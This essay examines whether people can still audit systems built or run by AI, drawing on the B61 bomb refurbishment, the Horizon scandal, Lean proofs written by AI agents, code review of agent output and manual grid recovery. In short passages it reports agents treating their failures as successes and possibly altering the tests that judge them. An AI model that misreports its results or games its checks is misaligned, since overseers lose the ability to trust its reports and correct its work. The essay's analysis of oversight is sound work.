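Even if every lost student were a lost programmer, a modest fall in enrolment would take effect slowly. Suppose 1,000 people maintain a kind of system and each works for 40 years. They need 25 newcomers a year to replace those who leave. If only 22 arrive each year, the group is short of 30 people, or 3%, after ten years. If employers stop hiring beginners altogether, it loses 250 people in that time, and its least experienced member has been there for a decade. A stop in hiring would therefore do far more harm than a modest fall in enrolment. A drop in hiring is easy to overlook at first because the experienced staff are still there to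 do the work.

### Which losses matter

People often lose obsolete skills, usually without harm. Few drivers today could start a car with a crank. Rocketdyne's redesigned Saturn V engine would have needed far less hand welding. If AI writes code better than people do, perhaps people will also lose the ability to write it, with little harm.

Bainbridge offers a good way to decide when operators need manual skills for emergencies. Where they can shut a process down simply and cheaply, it can stop automatically when something goes wrong, and nobody needs to know how to keep it running by hand. Some faults, such as certain ones in a nuclear reactor, develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to react, so manual skill is useless and the automatic response has to be reliable. Manual skill matters when the system has to keep going and a person has time to act. Examples include an aircraft in flight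 and a pension program, since the office cannot stop paying pensioners while it looks for a fault.

Auditing requires different skills. A pilot may never again need to tune a radio beacon, but still needs to notice that an altimeter is wrong when no warning sounds. A doctor who works with AI every day still has to recognise an adenoma that it has not marked. In some of the experiments that Sánchez reviewed, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this distinction in mind. They left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can fix a wrongly worded command with a quick search, and tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it. The AI group's lower score is therefore a loss in the skills that people need to check an AI's work, and the objection about obsolete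 skills does not answer it.

It may also be hard to give up the obsolete skill while keeping the useful one. The programmers without AI were probably better at finding errors because they had made so many while writing the code themselves. If nobody writes code by hand any more, people will have to get that experience some other way.

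## What a person needs in order to audit a system

An auditor needs more than experience of finding errors. A restaurant hygiene inspector, for example, must be able to enter the kitchen and open the fridges. The inspector also needs a rule about how cold a fridge should be, to judge whether nine degrees is too warm. They must know which foods become dangerous when warm, have no personal ties to the owner, and have enough time for the inspection. Either the inspector or the council that receives the report must also have the power to close the kitchen.

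A real audit therefore requires access to the evidence, a standard to judge by, the competence to find fault, independence from the audited party, time, and the power to act on the result. If any of these is missing, the inspector can still sign a certificate, but it is no longer good evidence that the food is safe. More of one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another, so adding a second expert inspector doesn't help if neither can enter the kitchen.

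### An officer who could not judge the tests

When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, it spent years following a 1960s requirement that the military no longer used. Other conditions for an audit were also unmet.

The Air Force had appointed a project officer to monitor NNSA's day-to-day work. Such officers met regularly with the agency, its laboratories and its factories, and advised a committee on whether a refurbishment should go ahead. This officer also had a testing plan to check the work against, which NNSA had designed and the Department of Defense had approved. But Air Force officials told GAO that the officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job.

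NNSA's tests departed substantially from the plan, and the officer did not alert the Air Force. The Air Force raised the missing tests only when NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. Anyone can compare the planned tests with the completed ones, but because every large project changes its plans, it takes an engineer to tell a harmless change from a serious one.

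Reviewers from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did see the problem. They were checking the work of Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb's nuclear components. After some tests failed, the reviewers and the Air Force recommended delaying production to allow more testing. NNSA went ahead anyway to keep to its schedule, which it described in its own plan as "success-oriented". The first refurbished bomb was due in June 2006, although the laboratories and factories had concluded that they needed until September 2008. The Livermore reviewers had the competence that the Air Force's officer lacked, but they could not stop production.

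NNSA later agreed to do more tests by the end of 2009. It had finished refurbishing the bombs in November 2008, so they would all be back in service before anyone saw the last results. GAO found that nobody had the promised assurance that the bombs would work as intended, though it did not find that they were faulty. The Department of Defense protested that the report blamed it too much for the delays. GAO replied that NNSA was responsible for finishing on time but that the department had failed to provide the necessary oversight.

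### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 2000. Many of its branch managers, known as subpostmasters, were shopkeepers who ran a post office counter under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the manager responsible. Some people went to prison for thefts that had never happened. Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people in total, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which reports the findings of a public inquiry.

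English prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and the change took effect in the year Horizon arrived. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. An accused manager now had to find a fault in the system, but lacked nearly everything needed to do so.

The first problem was the standard. Every four or five weeks, managers compared the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts that Horizon expected. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court's ruling on the system, explains that Horizon worked out these amounts from the opening balance and the transactions it had recorded since. Let L be the money really missing from the branch and e the amount by which Horizon's own figure was too high. The manager saw

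shortfall = L + e

Suppose a branch should hold £8,000, but Horizon has recorded a £500 deposit twice. It then expects £8,500, so a manager who correctly counts £8,000 appears to have lost £500. Counting the money again doesn't help, because the count can't separate a real loss from an error in Horizon's records. To tell them apart, the manager needs a record from outside Horizon, such as the bank's own list of deposits.

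Managers had little access to such evidence. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, held the detailed records, and even the Post Office had to request them. The court had to consider whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking. Fujitsu's staff could also insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge, so a manager who had kept every receipt might still have been unable to explain the accounts.

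Even with all the records, few shopkeepers could have diagnosed the fault. Fraser called Horizon extraordinarily complicated even for a computer system. It had grown for two decades and handled business for hundreds of organisations, including banks and the vehicle licensing agency. Managers could ring a helpline, but the people who understood the system worked for Fujitsu, whose contract depended on it. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and, in many cases, the prosecutor. Managers also had little time, because they had to settle the accounts before the next trading period. Horizon let them pay a shortfall or turn it into a debt, but not dispute it.

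The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. Even if that had been true, it would have been a poor reason to convict anyone. Suppose that in a given year Horizon falsely reports a large shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and one manager in 1,000 steals. Among 10,000 branches, there would be ten false shortfalls and ten thefts. A manager with a shortfall would then be as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though Horizon was correct for 99.9% of branches.

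In 2019 a group of 555 managers finally got something close to a real audit by suing. The two sides agreed on fifteen questions about Horizon for the court to answer, including whether bugs could cause shortfalls and whether anyone could alter accounts remotely. The court could order the Post Office to hand over documents, and each side had an IT expert. The hearings ran from March to July before an independent judge who could make a binding decision. The Post Office lost "on virtually every point", according to a note prepared for it and since published by the inquiry (*Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019)). The exception was the version of Horizon then in use, which the judge considered relatively robust.

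Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that the public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that the Horizon system could make errors. City AM adds that managers at both the Post Office and Fujitsu "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate.

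Horizon is weak evidence that audits fail because know-how disappears. Some of the people who ran the system knew about its faults or could have found them, but they worked for organisations that had reasons to deny the faults existed. Even if the Post Office had kept more programmers who understood Horizon, they would have needed the freedom to testify about its faults.

### Checking what one could not make

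The judge in the Horizon case did not need to know how to write an accounting system. GAO's auditors could not build a bomb, but over about a year they read plans, interviewed officials, toured three factories and established that tests were missing. They would have needed weapons engineers to find out whether the bomb would work without those tests. An outsider can often check whether people followed a procedure, but checking the product itself usually takes someone who knows the field better.

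Mathematics now offers a striking exception. In August 2026 dozens of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

for any whole number *n* greater than 2. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its staff, directing dozens of agents for 24 days, had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups. This is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's version has 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Nobody could read all that with care, and nobody has to.

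Both proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer gives definitions, then a statement, then a proof, all in code. A program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions called axioms. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

This guarantee has conditions, which Lean's reference manual sets out in order of strictness. In everyday use, a mark beside a theorem shows that the kernel has accepted its proof. But that proof may rest on another theorem whose proof is only a placeholder, so the user should also list every assumption the proof depends on. The manual recommends stricter precautions for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. The user writes the statement in a separate,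 trusted file. A tool then builds the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and can run it through a second, independently written checker. Checkers can have faults too, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a fault that could let a false proof through.

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed two independent checkers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no Lean code while the agents worked on the proof, except the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof also includes 106 files adapted from two earlier projects. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

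No proof checker can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean that look correct, with *a*, *b* and *c* as natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof.

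The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the writer requires *n* to be at least 3 and, through a slip elsewhere, also less than 1. No number meets both requirements, so the theorem is true only because there are no cases to check. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it, but the result would be worthless.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, people can rule this out by reading one line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Anthropic also compared its statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and that they matched. The classification is harder to check because its statement has to define every group on the list. According to Xena, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, only one in every 7,700 lines of the project. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of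 the 26 exceptional groups known as the sporadic groups.

Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If an agent had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one let in groups that don't belong, every real group would still be on the list, and the theorem could still be proved.

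Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

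The other conditions of an audit still apply to proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he couldn't make any claims until he saw the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He therefore depended on the company he was auditing for access, though he had the standing to refuse to vouch for the result without it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he then checked for cheating by having an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it found.

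These proofs are good evidence against the idea that only the people who made something can check it. The experts who made the classification had also checked it for decades, yet the computer version exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. In an earlier, smaller project, Johan Commelin's team used Lean to verify a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze "without fully understanding" it, according to Lean (2026), and also simplified it.

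But someone still has to read the statement, which takes training in both mathematics and Lean. Buzzard was the obvious auditor because he had been leading a project since 2024 to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean by hand. Mathlib's definitions deserve trust largely because experts have reviewed them, and that review is slow. The Next Web counted about 3,000 open proposals for the library, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Computer checking greatly reduces how much people have to understand, but experts still have to understand the rest, and it is unclear how the next generation will learn to do so if agents write all the proofs.

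### When nobody has written down the standard

Programmers can use the same method on ordinary software if they can state exactly what it should do. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a case in de Moura's *Lean* (2026). An AI converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved a theorem about it. For any file smaller than about a gigabyte, and at every compression level,

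decompress(compress(file)) = file

This guarantee is valuable because a compression program must not damage files. But a useless program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation. The new version also had to pass zlib's ordinary tests. Even for a small program with a clear purpose, a one-line equation covers only part of what users want.

A pension system is much harder to specify. A team could turn the pension regulations into formal rules and prove that the program follows them for every possible pensioner. This would be far better than testing a few hundred cases, and it would reveal the underpayments to widows if the formal rules treated remarriage correctly. But the regulations may be ambiguous about a widow who remarried abroad, or two courts may have read them differently. Somebody has to make a legal decision about which reading to use before the proof can begin.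 The program may also follow rules that nobody wrote down, such as the one-day delay for pay group 7. If the team leaves the delay out of the specification, a new program without it will pass the check, even if another office depends on the delay.

Auditing a power grid is difficult partly because proofs about its software depend on assumptions about the physical world. Engineers might prove that a control program never sends more than 100 megawatts down a line rated for 100, but the proof assumes that the meters are accurate and the rating is right. On a hot, still day, the line may overheat at 90 megawatts even though the proof is valid. Other questions have no correct answer to prove. If there is too little power for everyone, the operator has to decide which district to cut off first, and hospital staff, steelworks managers and suburban residents will disagree about the choice.

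The B61 shows what can happen when people check carefully against the wrong standard. The 1960s requirement no longer served any purpose, so even a perfect proof that NNSA's substitute material met it would not have helped. NNSA needed an officer who knew how the Air Force used the bomb.

Auditing a system takes practitioners' knowledge, but often of a different kind from the knowledge needed to build it. A benefits officer who has dealt with hundreds of widows may judge a formal pension rule better than the programmer who could write it. Audits depend more on such people as computers do more of the checking, but an office that automates its casework may lose them along with its programmers.

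### What the law demands

Some governments have begun to require human oversight by law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that help decide who receives public benefits and those that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

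These articles cover competence, the power to act, and some of the access an overseer needs, but they are weaker on the other conditions. The overseer may be an employee of the organisation that runs the system, and for most high-risk uses the maker can assess its own compliance. The articles set no minimum time for examining a decision. They also don't specify how people should stay competent after years of watching a system that rarely fails, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

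Article 14 would not have helped the subpostmasters, because Horizon was an ordinary accounting program. For the same reason, it probably doesn't cover a pension program that an AI agent wrote, unless the program itself counts as AI.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and power supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

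Britain has no comparable law. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published a call by Andy Burnham for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. His government wants to use its G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now the call places no legal duty on anyone who runs such a system.

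## Software written by AI and the people who must answer for it

Most software teams used code review as a form of human oversight long before any law required such oversight. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. When an AI agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code.

### What code review was for

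A programmer submits a code change through a review tool, which displays the old and new lines together. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the programmer revises the code or argues back until the reviewers are satisfied or the programmer gives up. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the practice at Google, where more than 25,000 developers made about 20,000 changes every working day. One reviewer was usually enough. This process is much lighter than the inspections that IBM's Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings.

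Programmers say they review code mainly to find defects, but they find fewer than they expect. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 people at Microsoft review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject and surveyed 873 programmers. Only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were minor logic errors. Review did more to spread knowledge of the code and keep team members aware of each other's work.

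The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that it was meant to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review is therefore one way for people to share what Naur called the theory of a program.

Code review also establishes who is responsible for a change. If a pension office's software underpays a widow, the office can look up who wrote the faulty change and who approved it, and both should be able to explain it. If an AI agent wrote the change, only the person who approved it can answer for it.

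### The hours it would take

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between February and May 2026, with 20 people who build software-engineering agents. One developer said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines and now came to 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," the developer said, adding that people had started to give up. Another described a backlog of unreviewed changes that colleagues had produced quickly.

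A widely used guideline for code-review speed comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code over ten months ending in 2006. Reviewers who went faster found fewer defects per line. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* recommends reading at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time. It suggests that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.

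If N is the number of lines and r the number a reviewer reads in an hour, then

hours = N / r

A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 45 minutes for the 300 lines that a developer might once have written in a week. The same reviewer would need 25 hours for 10,000 lines and 50 hours for 20,000.

Even 400 lines an hour may be too fast. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where programmers who inspected their colleagues' code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68% of the defects, while those who checked their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14%. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because programmers may be poor judges of their own work at any speed. But at 200 lines an hour, the week's reading would take 50 to 100 hours.

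The Cisco limits were an ideal even then. The study's figures give an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum of 400, though a few very large reviews could have raised the average. The company that ran the study also sold the review tool. Not every line needs equal care, since some of an agent's output is repetition. Lyu and colleagues heard of an agent that wrote the same thousand lines in two places and also left the old version in the program. The reader still has to work out which version is in use.

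One organisation in the study expected its AI-generated code to grow from about four million lines a year to 15 million a month. Reading 15 million lines at 400 an hour would take 37,500 hours, or more than 230 people working full-time for a month.

### Whether reviewers still read

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of code comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period.

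This may mean that reviewers had grown careless with agents' work, or that the agents had improved and needed less correction. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality directly, so the study can't show which is right.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a different trend. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. This is compatible with the previous result, which concerns how closely people reviewed code rather than whether they reviewed it at all.

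Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The distinction matters in practice because someone who asked for a change and wants it finished is not an independent check on it.

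### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, wrote two blog posts in February 2026 about what happens to a team that stops understanding its own program. She called the problem cognitive debt, a term already in use. Her second post defines it as the gap that builds up between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why the system works and can be changed.

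Storey's example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could not make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

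The students themselves blamed technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. A pension program that repeats the same formula in five places has technical debt, which a programmer who has never met the team can see and tidy up. If nobody in the office knows why the program treats one group of pensioners differently, the office has cognitive debt. This can happen even when the code is tidy, and tidying the code does not reduce it.

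AI may reduce technical debt while increasing cognitive debt. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) argues that agents can reduce technical debt by cleaning up code and writing tests. But programmers who write code themselves, even badly, form some idea of how it works, and they may accept an agent's code without forming one. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues supports this, since students with an agent built better web pages but understood them less. Storey also describes "intent debt", the lack of any record of what a program is for. The unexplained delay for pay group 7 would be an example.

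Some readers objected that Storey was describing ordinary bad engineering, which clear specifications and careful review would prevent. She agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes it so easy to add to a program that even disciplined teams have to deliberately slow down. One student team is weak evidence for this, and students surely lost track of how their own programs worked before AI. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues suggest that professionals have the problem too. One participant knew there was "a landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had no choice but to carry on.

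When such code fails, some teams ask an AI to fix it and then run their tests on the result. This keeps the program running without anyone learning how it works. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 practitioners about twelve practices, and this one had the least support, with 54% rating it effective.

Nobody has a good measure of cognitive debt yet. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes it in practical terms as a state in which nobody on the team can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. A manager could find this out by asking the team, but probably not by looking at its output.

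### The argument for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, thinks people should stop reviewing most code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) starts from the premise that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. While a human reviewer sees the changed lines, an agent can read the whole file, its history, the tests and the documentation, then write and test a correction. It can also explain each change on demand, which serves review's purpose of spreading knowledge.

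The evidence for this premise is uneven. Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in public software projects. Success rates rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years, but those faults had already been reported, whereas a reviewer has to find new ones. The paper also relies on older studies of AI review, which found the AI's comments comparable to those of trained people in a fair proportion of cases. Models have improved a great deal since, so the premise probably holds better for finding faults than these studies could show. Bacchelli and Bird's results also suggest that human reviewers set a low standard for finding faults.

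The argument for ending code review is weaker when it comes to whether people will still understand the code. An agent can explain every change, but the team may read none of the explanations. Monperrus concedes that informal conversation between colleagues could decline, and recommends replacing it with mentoring and pair programming (two people working on the same code together). Both would take up some of the time saved by ending review.

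The next premise is that people cannot keep reviewing all the code that agents write. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, or four to six hours in a 40-hour week. At 400 lines an hour, each can review 1,600 to 2,400 lines a week. One colleague producing 10,000 lines a week would therefore use up the review time of four to six others. Monperrus expects those reviewers to approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so review would delay the work without providing real assurance.

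Finally, Monperrus argues that human review now costs more than it is worth. The reasoning is easier to judge with symbols. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault the agents have missed, d the chance that a human reviewer finds it, L the damage it would do, and c the cost of the review. Human review pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an hour's review costs $100, one change in 500 has such a fault, and the reviewer would find one in four of them. Then p × d is 0.0005, and the review is worthwhile only if the fault would do more than $200,000 of damage. Few faults on an ordinary website would do that much, but a wrong formula in a national pension program easily could.

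Monperrus accepts this distinction. Under the proposal, agents would approve routine changes, and people would step in when an agent flags uncertainty or when a change is high-risk, such as a new overall design or code that a named person must legally answer for. The claim that the balance has already tipped depends on p and d, but the paper estimates neither. The calculation also leaves out what the reviewer would have learned by reading the code.

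The plan depends heavily on agents knowing when to ask for help, but the agents in Factory's test on old programming languages almost always treated their failures as successes. Monperrus's remedy is to have several different agents review each change and require them to agree. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but if they all miss the same error, they will approve the change without alerting a person.

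### What practitioners object to

Agarwal and colleagues collected programmers' writing about code review from blogs and Reddit. They sampled 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026, used a language model to label the passages, and worked out by hand how the claims were related. The findings describe programmers' opinions, which the researchers present as claims to test. Vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell are probably over-represented, and AI may have written some of the documents.

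Many of the programmers' complaints support Monperrus's claim that human review of agents' work is often poor. The programmers describe reviewers skimming because there is too much to read, and approving polished code because it looks professional. AI-written code also comes without anyone who can say what it was meant to do, so the reviewer has to guess.

The objections are mainly about what review does for the reviewers. "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it," one practitioner wrote. Others said that juniors who never read changes carefully don't come to understand the program, and that AI reviewers rarely pass on the knowledge a senior colleague would. Reviewers who read less also get less practice, which makes their next reviews worse. Some doubted that people who no longer write code could review it for long. The experiments on novice programmers make this plausible,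 but nobody has followed a team for long enough to see it happen.

Practitioners disagreed about whether AI reviewers find the faults that matter. One reported that a commercial tool caught about 82% of planted faults. Another said such tools catch style problems but miss faults that appear only when a system is busy. Newer models may be good enough to end this disagreement in the tools' favour, but the objection about ownership would remain.

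Monperrus replies to a version of that objection by arguing that ethical and legal responsibility belongs with the people who decide what the software should do and who monitor it in use, and that reading each change was never a good way to exercise that responsibility. This is a fair point about privacy policy or the design of a benefit. It is less convincing after something has gone wrong, when somebody has to explain to the widow, or to a court, why the program did what it did. One practitioner in the sample thought review improved when a team refused to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

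Like Monperrus, many practitioners want people to review only risky changes and routine ones to go through automatically. They disagree with Monperrus about how much a team loses by never reading the routine ones. A team that has stopped reading them may find it hard to recognise which changes are risky.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Coding agents built it under the direction of an operator who had no formal training in software engineering, could not have built it alone and had to work without reading the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice, in June and August 2026, and compared the answers with six months of project records.

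The operator described each new feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent then wrote the code and ran the tests, and a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation reviewed the code. The operator then tried the feature on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, models from several companies independently answered the same question, and the operator weighed their answers.

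The operator therefore kept control by deciding what to build, which lessons the agents should carry into later sessions, and what went into use. Agents wrote the code and did most of the technical review. This resembles what Monperrus proposes, except that here a person approved every release.

The operator checked tests by having the agents recreate the faults they were supposed to catch and confirming that the tests failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when writing them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%, and missed the other 15. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it shows only that checks existed for those 69 items, not that the platform was secure.

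The worst failures were in the checks themselves. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 80 of 100 scheduled checks returned a result and 76 passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 95% instead of 76%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted repairs, which disrupted the practice's operations.

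The operator could judge whatever appeared on a screen. Somebody who knows how a healthcare practice runs can see that an appointment is in the wrong place without understanding the code. But a missing backup goes unnoticed until somebody needs it. The operator could check for such problems only through reports written by software, and so lacked the direct access to evidence that an audit requires. Adding another reviewing agent gave the operator one more report to judge.

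These findings are hard to generalise. Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform with no comparison, so they could not say whether the method led to fewer faults than ordinary programming. They also did not assess whether the platform complied with health-privacy law. The operator had helped to create the method and may have described it too favourably. The agents that reviewed the code belonged to the same family of models as the one that wrote it, so they might have missed the same mistakes. The records contain only the failures that somebody noticed.

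But a single case can disprove a general claim. This one shows that a person who can't write software can direct agents to build a working system and find real faults in it. It also shows that passing checks can give false reassurance.

### Why a coding agent is not quite a compiler

Programmers already trust one kind of machine-written code, the instructions a compiler produces, and hardly any of them read it. A practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues recalled that people once distrusted compilers and checked their output, but mostly stopped. The practitioner expected that "AI will be the same thing."

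Ferris and Bonilla trace how that trust developed after FORTRAN replaced much hand-written machine code in the 1950s. Researchers proved a simple compiler correct in 1967, and a set of standard test programs for FORTRAN followed in 1973. Later methods checked each translation separately, and by 2009 researchers had proved a realistic compiler correct. Researchers also ran the same random programs through several compilers and compared the results. As reading the output became impractical, people developed other ways of checking it, some much stricter than reading.

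All these methods depend on a clear standard of correctness. A compiler starts from a complete program in a language with defined rules, so people can determine whether the translation is right. An agent starts from a request such as "correctly pay widows who have remarried" and has to fill in the missing details. As Ferris and Bonilla point out, agents also work in changing surroundings and may alter the tests meant to judge them. The comparison between compilers and agents holds best where people can state exactly what they want, as with the compression program that an AI rewrote and proved correct in Lean.

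A compiler is also predictable, normally giving the same output for the same input and settings. But participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues ran the same agent twice and got different scores. They also found that a supplier's update to the underlying model could change a system's behaviour even when the team had altered nothing.

Programmers who use a compiler keep and understand their source code and can throw away the machine code, whereas teams that use agents usually keep the generated code and may have lost the request behind it. To make agents work more like compilers, one participant proposed that teams preserve the specification and tests and have AI write the code afresh whenever they need it. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents rated this idea effective. It would spare people from having to understand old code only if the specification contained everything that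 mattered, including any delay that another office had come to rely on.

Writing such a specification takes people who know the work. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) discusses an argument by Ajey Gore, who uses examples from ride-hailing. A "correct" estimate of a car's arrival time, for instance, means something different in Jakarta than in Ho Chi Minh City. Gore imagines a team of ten engineers becoming three engineers and seven people who define what counts as correct and check whether the software meets that definition.

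Compilers also have the advantage of being widely used. Millions of programs pass through a popular compiler, so somebody is likely to run into a serious fault, and its developers can then fix it for everyone. The payroll program that an agent wrote for one healthcare practice has no other users, so if it underpays a nurse, the practice has to discover the error itself.

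## Running and repairing infrastructure by hand

If a healthcare practice's payroll program underpays a nurse, the practice can get by for a month or two without repairing the program, because somebody can work out the wages with a calculator and a copy of the rota. This is a manual fallback, people's ability to run a system without its automation, if only at reduced capacity. That person has to understand wages but not the program, so a fallback can protect people from faults in software that nobody on the staff can read.

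A manual fallback requires a physical means of control, people who know how to use it, recent practice, and enough time to act before harm is done. If a payroll program fails, for example, the employer needs a record of hours worked and a way to send money without the program. Someone must know the overtime rules and have applied them recently enough to get them right, and the work must be finished by payday. At ten minutes per person, payroll for 30 people takes five hours, but payroll for 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people.

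### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies had to switch to manual operation, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, through which North American utilities share warnings. Crews went to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. An earlier SANS analysis found that all customers had power again within three to six hours. At one company, the attack disconnected 30 substations and cut off 80,000 customers at about 3:30 p.m., and the company had restored power to all of them by 6:56 p.m.

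The crews had breakers they could work by hand and knew which ones to close, and most homes can go a few hours without power. It also helped that a live line stays live until something disconnects it, which is why the SANS analyst had seen many utilities lose their control computers for a time without a power cut.

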